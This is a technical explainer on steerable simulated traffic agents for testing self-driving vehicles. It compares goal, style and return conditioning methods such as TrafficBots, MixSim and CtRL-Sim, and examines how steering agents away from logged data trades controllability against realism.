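# Controllability and realism in steerable driving simulators: why they conflict and how to measure the trade-off

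## What steerable traffic agents are and why testers need them to be realistic

Developers of self-driving vehicles do much of their safety testing in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody and engineers can repeat a dangerous moment as often as necessary. A simulated road needs other traffic. Steerable traffic agents are simulated road users, mostly learned from recordings of real driving. A tester can tell them where to go, what kind of driver to be or how well to fare. The automated driving system being tested for safety is the vehicle under test, and every other simulated road user is an agent.

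Suppose an engineer wants to test how a vehicle copes with a late cut-in. The vehicle drives at a steady speed, and a simulated car from the next lane is meant to pull across in front of it, later and closer than most drivers would. The engineer runs this a few hundred times, and in some runs the two collide. Whether those collisions reveal a problem with the vehicle under test depends at least as much on how the other car behaved. If the agent controlling that car swerved across at an angle no driver would choose, the crash is a fault of the simulator, and tuning the vehicle to avoid it may make it brake for things that never happen on real roads.

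UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that the benchmark is "the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver". According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the system must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided, but if no driver could have avoided the crash, the system can only reduce its severity. Cut-ins are one of the three types of event that the regulation treats this way. Because the benchmark covers only how the driver behind responds to a cut-in, an engineer who steers an agent into one must also show that the cut-in itself is realistic.

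That defence is becoming a legal matter. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

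Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) write in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that if one scenario in ten contains unintended behaviour, engineers need a lot of time to tell real failures from artefacts. The share of artefacts among crashes may be much higher than one in ten. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 runs contain a misbehaving agent and 30 of those end in a crash, while the other 900 runs produce 9 crashes. The engineer then has to look through 39 crashes, 30 of which are artefacts that provide no information about real roads.

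### Four ways to drive the other cars

The simplest method is to replay the log, the recording of real traffic from which the scene comes. Each replayed car does exactly what a real road user did, so the traffic is fully realistic as long as the vehicle under test stays where the recording car was. If it brakes a little earlier, the other cars don't react, which makes the simulation ineffective for validation according to the review *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (2024). *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) adds that replay makes people look far more aggressive than they are, because a replayed car never gives way. The engineer can control only which recording to replay, and even a recording of a late cut-in may not reproduce one, because the cut-in was late only relative to the recording car.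 If the vehicle under test is ten metres further back, the cut-in becomes an ordinary lane change, and if the vehicle is ten metres further ahead, the replayed car may drive into its side.

Agents that follow hand-written rules react to the cars around them, unlike replayed ones. The commonly used Intelligent Driver Model computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap closes, using a few parameters such as a desired speed and a desired time gap. An engineer can read and set every parameter, a kind of control that learned agents rarely match. The model only covers following, so the engineer has to script a cut-in or use a second set of rules for changing lanes. Montali and colleagues regard such agents as too accommodating, the opposite fault to replay. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated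 and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that rules capture aggregate traffic patterns but find that they do poorly at reproducing how much individual drivers vary.

Imitation learning takes the behaviour from the log without copying the tracks. It trains a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to its next action. In the plainest version, behaviour cloning, training minimises the average mismatch between the policy's action and the action of the recorded driver in the same situation:

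L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i)

Here s_i is a recorded situation, a_i is what the driver did in it, ℓ measures the mismatch, and θ denotes the network's weights. The resulting policy drives much like the logged humans, except that it collides and leaves the road more often. Cornelisse and colleagues report that agents from the top two entries in the 2024 edition of Waymo's simulation challenge collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%, while the recorded humans rarely or never did either. Imitation alone also gives testers no way to steer the agents, so an engineer who wants a late cut-in has to keep sampling until one occurs.

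In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, and the policy learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Cornelisse and colleagues gave each agent +1 for reaching a target position, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road, and trained them by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive against each other. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, the agents reached 99.8% of their targets in 10,000 unseen scenes, with collisions at 0.44% and off-road events at 0.31%. The gap to the imitation models may be smaller than it appears, because the 0.44% is the average share of agents that collide in each scene, and the share of scenes with any collision would be higher. The paper calls agents reliable when they do what their designer intended. These agents are not necessarily realistic, because the reward contains no term for driving like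 a person. Rahmani and colleagues warn that self-play alone can settle on strategies no human uses. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a tester who wants different behavior also needs a new reward, and typically a new round of training.

Most steerable agents are therefore hybrids. They learn from logs, as in imitation, but their policy takes an extra input that the tester can set when the simulation runs. *Towards realistic controllable driving simulators* (Lioutas, 2025) steers agents with waypoints and target speeds. *CtRL-Sim* (2024) uses the return, which is the sum of rewards an agent should collect from now to the end of the scene, so that a tester can ask for a careful or reckless driver. Lu and colleagues provide four controls, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. They say these let an engineer isolate one variable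 or reproduce a particular edge case.

### Policy, condition and support in one lane change

In a late cut-in, the agent is in the right-hand lane behind a slow lorry, and the vehicle under test is coming up on the left. The agent observes its own speed, the lane edges, the lorry and the approaching vehicle ten times a second. Its policy π(a | o) assigns a probability to each possible action a (brake, hold or steer left) given the observation o. The simulator draws one action, advances the scene by a tenth of a second and repeats. The vehicle under test also acts during that time, perhaps by closing the gap, and the agent's next observation includes the change. A simulation that runs this way is called closed-loop, and one simulated continuation of the scene is called a rollout.

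An open-loop simulator instead computes the agent's whole path in advance, so the agent completes its merge even if the gap has closed. Montali and colleagues exclude open-loop entries from their leaderboard. They also require the traffic model to be separable from the model that drives the automated vehicle, so that a tester could substitute any driving system and have the traffic respond to it.

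Steering adds a condition c to the policy, which becomes π(a | o, c). The condition might be a point in the left lane sixty metres ahead, a learned vector that represents an impatient style, or a low target for safety. The value the tester sets is called the request. During training, c describes what the driver in the log went on to do, so condition and behaviour always agree. At test time, the tester can make an off-record request, such as asking a driver who stayed behind the lorry in the log to pull out.

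The training distribution is how often each combination of observation, condition and action occurs in the logs. Its support is the set of combinations that occur at all, but the edge of this set is blurred in finite logs, because a combination with two examples is hardly better covered than one with none. Pulling out from behind a lorry may have thousands of examples with a two-second gap and only a few with a half-second gap. Pulling out into a half-second gap for no visible reason, with an empty lane ahead, may have none, even though the logs contain many empty lanes and some tight merges, because these have to occur in the same example to count. Inputs that the data hardly covers are out of distribution. The network still returns an action for them, but no recorded driver did anything comparable.

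### The scene that most studies use

The support therefore depends on the dataset, which for most work on steerable agents is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced this dataset, which contains about 574 hours of traffic from six US cities in 20-second segments. Waymo's simulation challenge cuts the segments into overlapping windows, 486,995 of them for training. Each window has 91 samples at 10 per second. The first 11 samples cover 1.1 seconds of history, including the present moment, and the agents' motion has to be simulated for the other 80, which cover the next 8 seconds. A scene has up to 128 agents, including the automated vehicle. They are represented as boxes with a position, size, heading and velocity on a map of lanes, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs, so these simulations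 use no camera images. Lu and colleagues use the same set-up.

Two features of the data matter to anyone who wants to call an agent realistic. First, Ettinger and colleagues selected the scenes by searching a far larger collection for interactions such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. This helps the engineer testing a cut-in, but it means that these interactions don't occur as often on the road as they do in the dataset. Second, not all the driving is human. Waymo's *Motion* page describes the recording car's driving as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous.

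The logged driving may also be calmer than real traffic. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, filmed driverless taxis in the Phoenix area from a helicopter and compared their driving with the dataset. They found that the dataset under-represents short headways and abrupt decelerations. One possible cause is the processing, which smooths each track using later frames as well as earlier ones. The robotaxis were filmed in one area in 2023, while the dataset was recorded in several cities before 2021, so some of the difference may come from newer software or different streets. The comparison also doesn't directly test how well the dataset captures human drivers. Still, a late cut-in involves short headways and hard braking, so an engineer should not assume that the log covers them well.

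### Behaviour native to the simulator

A request that takes an agent beyond the data can produce what Rahmani and colleagues call sim-native behaviours, which are internally consistent but match no observed pattern of human driving. For example, a car cutting in may obey physics, stay on the road and respond to its neighbours, yet merge in a way that no recorded person does. Their survey lists aggressive return targets and extreme samples of a learned personality as likely sources. Lu and colleagues also note that excessive guidance can produce unrealistic trajectories.

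Rahmani and colleagues call it an open problem to quantify the boundary between controlled-but-realistic and controlled-but-implausible behaviour, and they ask for evaluation frameworks that explicitly measure the trade-off between controllability and realism. They list "controllability fidelity", meaning whether steering has the intended effect without degrading realism, among the things the field measures too little. It seems better to use control fidelity only for how reliably a request produces the requested behaviour and to measure the loss of realism separately, because an agent can do well on either and badly on the other. For example, Montali and colleagues observe that static agents can push the collision rate to zero, so a tester who requested safe driving and counted only collisions would rate traffic that never moves as a success.

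The definition of sim-native behaviour also depends on the word "observed". A manoeuvre missing from 574 hours of recordings may be one that nobody performs, or one that somebody performs every week in a city the recordings don't cover. So it matters which kind of realism a tester wants.

In the weakest sense, a behaviour is realistic if some human driver shows it. Simulated traffic has overall realism if it contains the various behaviours in the same proportions as real driving, which is the definition Montali and colleagues adopt for their challenge. A steered agent has realism given the request if it behaves like the people who really did what the tester asked for.

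Whether the engineer's cut-in counts as realistic depends on which sense is used. The weakest sense requires only that some driver somewhere once merged that tightly, which would excuse almost anything. Overall realism is too strict. If one real driver in a thousand cuts in late and the engineer requests it in every rollout, the proportions are wrong by design, and even a perfect copy of a late-merging human would score worse than an agent that ignored the request. To decide whether the crash is a finding, the engineer needs to compare the agent's gap, angle and speed with those of drivers who did cut in late. But the log may contain only a handful of them, and fewer than real traffic would produce if the result of Zhang and colleagues carries over to human drivers.

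## Steering an agent by its goal or its driving style

An engineer who wants a late cut-in can tell the agent where to go, what kind of driver to be, or both. A goal is a place, such as a point in the left lane, and a style is how the agent drives there. Rahmani and colleagues list other conditions, including rules, interaction types and plain language. Goals are the easiest to check, because a tester can see whether the agent arrived.

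Goals range from tight ones, which set a point to reach and a time limit, to loose ones, which give only the general direction of travel. The policy has to fill in whatever the goal leaves open, based on its training.

### A final position

In 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues trained self-play agents to reach a goal point, which is the last recorded position of the road user each agent replaces. An agent succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of this point during the scene's 91 steps, and the simulator then removes it. The network receives the goal with the agent's information about itself, combines them with the visible road and nearby agents, and chooses one of 91 pairs of acceleration and steering angle. A tester steers the agent by moving the goal point, but the policy still determines the path, the speed and the gap the agent merges into.

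The 99.8% success rate includes many agents that start right next to their goals and only have to stay put. Without them, the success rate on the training scenes falls from 99.84% to 99.40%, and the off-road rate rises from 0.26% to 0.6%. In about 9% of the unseen test scenes, at least one agent collided, left the road or failed to reach its goal.

The agents did much worse on unusual requests. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 scenes with 27 agents and placed the goals behind the agents, which rarely happens in the logs. The agents reached 53.5% of these goals, and 10% of the agents collided. With the original goals, all of them arrived and none collided. Fifteen minutes of extra training on the same 13 scenes raised the success rate to 100%. So the agents can learn a new kind of request quickly, but the experiment doesn't show how they would handle a goal behind them in a scene they hadn't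 trained on.

None of these figures measures how human-like the agents' driving is, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured this for similar agents with a slightly different reward. It used the realism meta-metric, the overall score in Waymo's simulation challenge, which is higher when simulated traffic matches the logs more closely. The goal-reaching agents scored 0.680, compared with 0.755 for a strong imitation model.

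Much of the mismatch was in pace. The agents finished in 38 steps on average, or less than four seconds. They were 13.3 metres from the logged position along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres to the side. The agents finished quickly because, in this kind of training, a reward counts for less the later it comes. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the average rose to 64 steps and the score to 0.725.

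If an engineer gives an unpenalised agent a goal point in the left lane, the agent will probably cut in quickly. That speed comes from how the reward discounts time, so it isn't evidence of how impatient drivers merge.

### Waypoints and a target speed

*Control-ITRA* (Lioutas, Ścibior and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester set a list of waypoints, anywhere on the map, for the agent to pass through in order. The network's input is an image of the scene from above, centred on the agent, in which the simulator draws the next waypoint as a circle. Once the agent comes within 2 metres of the waypoint, the simulator replaces the circle with the next one. The agent has no deadline and should ignore a waypoint that it cannot reach safely. An agent with no circle in its image drives as it would without steering.

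The tester can also set a target speed, which enters the network by a different way. Before each intermediate layer, the model rescales and shifts the layer's input x:

x̃ = γ(v̄, h) · x + β(v̄, h)

Here v̄ is the target speed, h is the network's memory of the scene so far, and γ and β are learned functions. With γ = 1 and β = 0 the input passes through unchanged, which switches the control off. Because the target speed acts on all of these layers, it can change much more than how hard the agent accelerates, possibly including the gaps the agent accepts.

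How a policy responds to a waypoint depends on how waypoints were chosen in training. The simplest choice is the driver's position at the end of each four-second training segment. Lioutas and colleagues trained one model this way and another with waypoints at random distances along the logged path. In four-second tests, the end-of-segment model reached 99% of its waypoints and the random-distance model reached 80%. In eight-second tests, with the waypoint at the driver's position after eight seconds, the collision rate was 29% for the end-of-segment model and 3% for the random-distance model. The end-of-segment model had learned that a waypoint is always four seconds away, so it sped up to cover eight seconds of driving in four.

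The target-speed experiment used roads that the model had not seen in training, with seven targets from 0 to 110 km/h. In traffic, asking for 35 km/h raised the share of agents that reached that speed from 28.5% to 46.8%, but it also raised the collision rate from 21% to 35%. Asking for 110 km/h had almost no effect on speed, with only 0.1% of agents reaching the target, yet the collision rate still rose from 22% to 41%. The missed target is unsurprising, because the episodes last 20 seconds on single-lane roads and the training data contains few high speeds. The collisions matter more to a tester, because someone who checked only the speed would conclude that the request had no effect, when it had nearly doubled the agent's chance of crashing.

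Lioutas and colleagues conclude that the model can meet its conditions in new places without committing more infractions. This is true for waypoints in traffic, where collisions fell from 21% to 11%, but not for target speeds of 35 km/h and above. They did expect more collisions at those speeds, because they use target speed as an indirect control for aggressiveness.

### A route along the lanes

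A route specifies which lanes an agent uses but not its exact positions. *MIXSIM* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) represents the map as a graph whose nodes are short lane segments, with edges connecting each segment to the ones before and after it and to its left and right neighbours. A route is a path through this graph, u₀, u₁, …, u_L, and a cut-in is a route with a step to the left neighbour. The network computes features for each lane segment, gathers those along the route, combines them with the agent's own features and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. The policy controls the agent's speed, its position within the lane and exactly when it crosses the line. The agent can also swerve slightly to avoid another road user, which an agent tied to a recorded path cannot do.

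A tester can write a route directly or infer one from a log by finding the sequence of lane segments that best fits the recorded positions. MixSim can also sample plausible routes from a second learned model or search for the route that brings an agent closest to hitting the vehicle under test.

When the model re-simulated city scenes with routes inferred from the logs, agents ended up 0.67 metres to the side of their logged tracks after six seconds, but 4.86 metres too far ahead or behind. The self-play agents showed the same pattern. The route specifies an agent's path but leaves its speed to the policy, so a user can request a cut-in but can't specify that it happen late. Suo and colleagues leave control over fast and slow driving to future work.

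Agents also followed routes that the logged drivers had not taken. In tests by Suo and colleagues, the distance between the requested route and the one driven was 0.03 for logged routes, 0.07 for sampled routes and 0.15 for routes from a hand-written rule, compared with 0.51 to 1.39 for a model without route input. Realism hardly changed, as the average difference between the histograms of simulated and reference driving, which is zero for a perfect match, went from 0.06 to 0.08. However, the reference driving came from simulated highway scenes, so the result is good evidence that the agents follow requested routes that aren't in the logs, but weaker evidence that they drive them as people would.

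Limiting the search for dangerous scenarios to an agent's route produced fewer collisions but more realistic acceleration. The route search caused a collision in 26.5% of attempts, compared with 43.7% for a search that could change the agent's trajectory freely. The histogram difference for acceleration (lower is more realistic) was 0.31 for the routes and 0.57 for the free trajectories. Both are well above MixSim's 0.10 when re-simulating ordinary highway traffic, so even a policy that drives well on normal routes accelerates less realistically when a search picks the route to cause a crash.

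### A destination with no arrival time

*TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a destination, a piece of the map up to about 20 metres long, such as a stretch of lane or road edge. The destination has no arrival time and usually lies beyond the agent's last recorded position. The logs don't contain destinations, so the researchers construct them. For a car on a lane, they start from the lane at its last recorded position and step forward several times, choosing a branch at random wherever the lane splits. They don't use the last position itself because a driver waiting at a red light when the recording ended did not mean to stay there.

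The network turns the destination into a list of features and joins this list to the agent's own features at every step. After the agent arrives, the simulator masks this input, and the agent continues without a goal. If the tester sets no destination, a classifier can use the map and the agent's history to choose one from up to 1,024 pieces of the map.

For the cut-in, the engineer might set the agent's destination to a stretch of the left lane beyond the lorry. The agent then has a reason to change lanes, but it can pull in ahead of the vehicle under test or wait and pull in behind it. Real drivers differ in this choice, so TrafficBots adds a second input for the differences that the destination doesn't explain.

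### How TrafficBots learns a personality

The second input is the personality, a vector of 16 numbers for each agent. TrafficBots learns it with a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an example into a few numbers and is trained to rebuild the example from them. A variational autoencoder compresses the example into a probability distribution and draws the numbers from it, so nearby values must also rebuild the example well. In a conditional one, the network that rebuilds the example also receives context, which here is the map, the traffic lights, the other agents and the destination.

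Training on one nine-second episode goes as follows:

1. An encoder reads the whole episode, including the eight seconds that the policy will have to reproduce. It outputs 16 means μ, one for each number in the vector. Another encoder reads only the first 1.1 seconds and outputs its own means μ′. The spreads σ and σ′ don't depend on the episode. The model learns them separately for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
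2. The model draws a personality z = μ + σε from the whole-episode distribution, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian.
3. The policy drives the agent through the eight seconds with z and the constructed destination as inputs. It acts on the simulated state at each step, so its errors accumulate as they would in use.
4. The model compares the result with the log, and training adjusts all the networks together.

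The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

L = L_rec + β · KL + L_dest

The reconstruction loss L_rec measures how far the simulated positions, headings and speeds are from the recorded ones. L_dest trains the classifier that predicts destinations, and β is a weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole-episode distribution is from the history-only one. For Gaussians with independent coordinates it is

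KL = Σ_j [ ln(σ′_j / σ_j) + (σ_j² + (μ_j − μ′_j)²) / (2σ′_j²) − ½ ]

The sum is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as their means move apart.

The first two terms conflict. L_rec is lowest when the personality vector contains as much of the future as possible, including the moment when the driver braked. Such a vector would reproduce the episode very well, but it would record one manoeuvre rather than describe a style. The KL term discourages this by penalising anything in the vector that the history-only encoder could not have predicted. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a weaker KL term gives better reconstructions and worse predictions.

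A tester who re-simulates a logged scene with a different driving system has the whole recording and can use the whole-episode encoder. To generate possible futures from a short history, the tester samples from the history-only distribution. In both cases, the agent keeps one vector for the whole rollout, on the assumption that a person's driving style doesn't change within a few seconds. The policy is deterministic, so two rollouts of the same scene differ only if a destination, a personality or the vehicle under test changes.

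*TrafficBots V1.5* (Zhang, Sakaridis and Van Gool, 2024), the updated version, drops the learned history-only distribution and samples personalities from a standard Gaussian, whatever the agent has done so far. This makes sampling simpler, but a car that has been tailgating for a second is now as likely to get a patient personality as any other car.

V1.5 also lets the vector carry more information by raising the threshold below which the KL term is ignored from 0.01 to 1.0. If the two distributions have equal spread, their means can differ by 1.4 standard deviations before any penalty applies, up from 0.14 in the original.

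V1.5 scored 0.699 on the realism meta-metric in the 2024 challenge, while the best entry scored 0.756. Zhang and colleagues note that the leading entries produced varied traffic without using goals or personalities. They suspect that the autoencoder and the losses on continuous positions limit their model's performance, but they ran no experiment to separate the causes. Their score also depended on generating 128 versions of each scene and submitting only the 32 with the fewest collisions. A tester who copied this step might discard many of the aggressive personalities without noticing.

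### Choosing a personality

Nobody can write down the 16 numbers for an impatient driver, so the engineer has to find them. One way is to search the logs for someone who merged late, run the whole-episode encoder on that recording and give the resulting vector of means to the agent behind the lorry. This tells the agent to drive like that person without the engineer having to define impatience. The vector may also contain details of the original scene, such as a slowdown for a pedestrian who isn't in the new one. Zhang and colleagues test how well their model reconstructs and predicts episodes, but those results don't show whether a personality taken from one scene produces the same style in another.

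The other way is to sample vectors and inspect the results. The engineer draws perhaps 200 vectors, runs the lorry scene with each and measures the gap when the agent crosses the line. The engineer should then try the vectors with the smallest gaps in other scenes, because a vector that produces a late merge here may only produce fast driving on an empty road. In one example from the TrafficBots paper, five rollouts of a car with similar destinations and different personalities varied in both speed and choice of lane, so the vector can affect where the agent goes as well as its driving style.

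Training doesn't tie impatience to a particular coordinate, so users can't rely on the easier method of turning up, say, coordinate 7 to get a more impatient driver. The losses depend only on how accurately the episode is rebuilt and how close the two distributions are, so swapping coordinates 7 and 12 throughout the encoders and the policy would leave every loss unchanged. Impatience could therefore end up in any coordinate, or be spread over several along with other traits.

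### Styles named in advance

The alternative is to decide what the control means before training. Target speed is the simplest case, since anyone can measure it in a log and check it in a rollout. But speed is only one part of driving style. As Lioutas and colleagues acknowledge, aggressiveness can also show in sharp turns or close following, and researchers have no agreed definition of it.

Chang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Driver Character*, chose courtesy and had to find a way to measure it. They consider two vehicles, A and B, where B is the agent. The courtesy of B's trajectory y_B is the difference it makes to how well A can expect to do:

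ψ(y_B) = E[r(Y_A) | x, y_B] − E[r(Y_A) | x]

Here x is what has happened so far, Y_A is A's future trajectory, and r is A's reward, for which the paper uses average speed. One expected value comes from a prediction conditioned on what B will do, and the other from a prediction made without that information. If A is predicted to average 20 m/s without it, but only 17 m/s given that B cuts in, the cut-in has a courtesy of −3. A positive value means that B made room.

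Courtesy is related to social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how much weight people give to others' outcomes compared with their own. Researchers often express this weight as an angle φ, where a driver maximises cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward. An angle of 0° is pure self-interest, and 45° weighs both rewards equally. Courtesy as Chang and colleagues define it covers only the effect on the other driver, so it cannot be used to distinguish a selfish driver from a clumsy one. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) illustrates the range of behaviour that such social controls aim to produce, from two cars coordinating their lane changes to one that keeps its speed and refuses to let another merge.

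Chang and colleagues used this measure to label the logged trajectories automatically, then trained a model to produce a trajectory for a requested ψ. Each logged scene contains only one courtesy value, so they added other plausible trajectories from the predictor. They also trained a component to estimate the range of courtesy possible in a scene, because on an empty road B can neither help nor hinder A. The tester sets a position within that range.

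For requests within this range, the typical difference between requested and measured courtesy was about 0.35 m/s. It rose to about 3.1 m/s when the requested values came from across the whole dataset, regardless of the scene. The same courtesy request led the agent to speed up to get out of A's way in some merges and to slow down to yield in other scenes.

Two features of the evaluation weaken the evidence. The same predictors supplied the training signal and measured courtesy in the tests, so any flaw in them would go undetected. The realism check gave the model only the real driver's own courtesy value, so it did not test whether a polite driver still drives like a person when made rude. In that check, the average error was 3.0 metres, slightly better than the 3.2 metres of an ordinary prediction model. The model also handles only one pair of vehicles, and it isn't yet a closed-loop agent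 because it outputs the whole trajectory at once.

Reinforcement learning can also produce named driving styles. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play policy that takes ten reward weights as input. Each agent draws new weights for every training episode and collects rewards according to them, so the policy learns what to do for any combination. A tester can then change the weights without retraining, which removes one drawback of reward-based agents. The researchers defined three profiles, Aggressive, Normal and Cautious.

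The names Cautious and Aggressive describe the agents' weights, and their effect on a vehicle under test can be unexpected. All five driving systems in the benchmark scored lower among Cautious agents than among Aggressive ones, in both ordinary and highly interactive scenes. One rule-based system fell from 20.8 to 8.4 out of 100 in the interactive scenes. A likely reason is that hesitant traffic can keep a system from reaching its goal, in which case it scores zero.

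In *Apollo World* (2026), making the agents more aggressive caused more collisions in scenes with dense interactions. The vehicle under test collided in 2.1% of cases with the most conservative setting, 3.8% with the default and 15.6% with the most aggressive one. The setting can therefore put pressure on the vehicle, but these collision rates aren't evidence that any human drives like the agents at the aggressive end.

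### What each form can specify

| Form | What the tester sets | What it can specify | What it cannot specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | A point to reach before the scene ends | Where the agent ends up | The path, the pace or the gap it merges into |
| Waypoints | Points in order, anywhere on the map | The path, as finely as the points are spaced | When the agent passes each point |
| Target speed | A speed | The speed to aim for | Following distance or willingness to yield |
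| Route | A sequence of lane segments | Turns and lane changes | Speed, or the exact moment of a lane change |
| Destination | A piece of the map | The general direction of travel | Arrival time, or whom the agent merges in front of |
| Personality | 16 numbers, found by example or by sampling | Differences in style that nobody has defined | A single named trait |
| Courtesy | A position within the range possible in the scene | How far the agent helps or hinders one other vehicle | Which manoeuvre it uses to do so |
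| Reward weights | Ten weights | Which outcomes the agent seeks or avoids | That a human would drive that way |

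## Steering an agent by the outcome it should get

Instead of giving an agent a goal or a style, a tester can specify the outcome it should get and leave the manoeuvre to the policy. For instance, a tester looking for dangerous cut-ins could ask for an agent that ends up too close to other cars. In this method, called return conditioning, the tester specifies the agent's return, which is its total reward over the rest of the scene. The policy learns from logs which actions tend to come before high and low returns.

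*CtRL-Sim* appears to have been the first system to steer simulated traffic this way.

### Adding rewards to recorded traffic

Logs contain positions but no rewards, so the CtRL-Sim researchers had to add them. They replayed scenes from the Waymo dataset in Nocturne, a light two-dimensional simulator, after adding a physics engine that limits how hard cars can brake or turn and lets them hit each other. At every tenth of a second, the program works out which acceleration and steering angle would take a car from its simulated state to its next logged one. It applies them and records three rewards:

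- **Goal:** 1 if the agent ever comes within 1 metre of its last logged position, otherwise 0.
- **Vehicle collision:** −10 for a step in contact with another vehicle, plus min(d, 15)/15, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle.
- **Road edge:** −10 for a step in contact with the edge, plus min(e, 5)/5, where e is the distance in metres to the nearest edge.

None of these rewards comfort, although the survey by Rahmani and colleagues describes the three as safety, progress and comfort.

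Because the reward includes distance terms, a request for a low vehicle return may produce either a crash or a car that tailgates. An agent that stays at least 15 metres from every other vehicle collects 1 per step, or 80 over eight seconds. An agent that spends those eight seconds 5 metres behind a lorry collects about 27 without touching anything, a loss nearly as large as five steps of contact would cause. The reward also does not depend on which vehicle is involved. In the late cut-in, the agent could meet the request by running into the lorry ahead of it, and the vehicle under test would drive past.

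The replay introduces errors of its own. In 1,000 test scenes, 2.8% of the replayed cars collided and 10.7% hit a road edge. Drivers in these logs hardly ever collide, so most of those collisions probably come from the replay. If the training scenes are similar, the model partly learns to associate low returns with replay errors. The researchers excluded cyclists, pedestrians and all scenes with traffic lights, which left 134,150 scenes for training.

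### Predicting the return, then the action

The model is a transformer, a network that predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. For each vehicle and time step, the sequence contains the vehicle's state and goal, its three returns and its action. The network therefore learns two things, which together give the joint probability of a return and an action:

p(a, G | s) = p(G | s) · π(a | s, G)

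Here s is the situation, including the goal, G is the return and a is the action. When the simulation runs, each step goes as follows:

1. The network predicts how likely each return is. It divides the range of each of the three returns into 350 bins and gives every bin a probability.
2. The program multiplies each probability by exp(κ × return), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a return.
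3. The network predicts an action from the situation and the three drawn returns, and the program samples one of 1,000 combinations of acceleration and steering.
4. The simulator advances by a tenth of a second, and the network predicts the returns afresh.

The reweighting in the second step is called tilting, and the tester controls it by setting a separate κ for each of the three rewards. At κ = 0 the agent imitates the logs. A positive κ favours better outcomes, and a negative κ favours worse ones.

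The Decision Transformer, an older method, requires the tester to specify the return directly, and so to know which returns are possible. *CtRL-Sim* compares tilting with a model of this kind whose target was always the highest return in the dataset. That model collided and left the road as rarely as agents tilted with κ = 10, but it reached fewer of its goals (63.3% against 72.9%) and finished farther from the logged end point (3.07 metres against 2.04, on average). This is probably because the highest return in the dataset is out of reach in most scenes, whereas tilting starts from the returns the model predicts for the scene at hand.

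One remaining weakness is that the program draws the three returns separately, so it can request that an agent reach its goal and crash on the way, even if no logged driver in that situation did both.

### Tilting worked by hand

Written out, the tilted distribution is

q(G) = p(G) · exp(κG) / Z(κ), with Z(κ) = Σ p(G) · exp(κG)

where Z(κ) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a drive can end in two ways. It ends in a crash, with return 0, 1% of the time, and normally, with return 1, the other 99%. With κ = −2, the crash keeps its weight of 0.01, because exp(0) = 1. The weight of the normal drive shrinks to 0.99 × exp(−2) = 0.134. The probability of a crash is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.134), or about 7%. With κ = −5, the normal drive's weight falls to 0.0067, and the probability of a crash rises to 60%.

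Each unit of κ multiplies the odds of a crash by the same factor, about 2.7, so a small step can change the probability of a crash very little at one setting and a great deal at another. The effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the normal drive had a return of 10, κ = −0.5 would do what κ = −5 does here. A value of κ that works well in one simulator is therefore a poor guide to the right value in another.

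### Why tilting is the smallest change

A tester who wants worse outcomes could change the distribution of predicted returns in many ways. The reason to use tilting is that it changes the distribution the least for a given average return, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

To see why, let q be the tilted distribution, let μ be its average return, and let r be any other distribution with the same average. The divergence of r from the original prediction p splits into two parts:

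KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(G) · ln[r(G)/q(G)] + Σ r(G) · ln[q(G)/p(G)]

The first part is KL(r ‖ q). In the second, the definition of q gives ln[q(G)/p(G)] = κG − ln Z(κ). Averaged over r, this is κμ − ln Z(κ), because r has average μ. So

KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ q) + κμ − ln Z(κ)

The last two terms are the same for every distribution with average μ. The first term is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so q is closer to the original than any other distribution with that average.

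With only two outcomes, the average return fixes the probability of a crash. With three, different mixes of outcomes can give the same average. Suppose that 1% of drives end in a crash (return 0), 9% in a close call (0.5) and 90% normally (1). Tilting with κ = −2 gives 6% crashes, 20% close calls and 74% normal drives, with an average return of 0.84. A tester could reach the same average by leaving close calls at 9% and raising crashes to nearly 12%, but the divergence would be 0.18, compared with 0.12 for tilting. Tilting spreads the deterioration over outcomes that were already somewhat likely, which is roughly what one would expect of a slightly worse driver.

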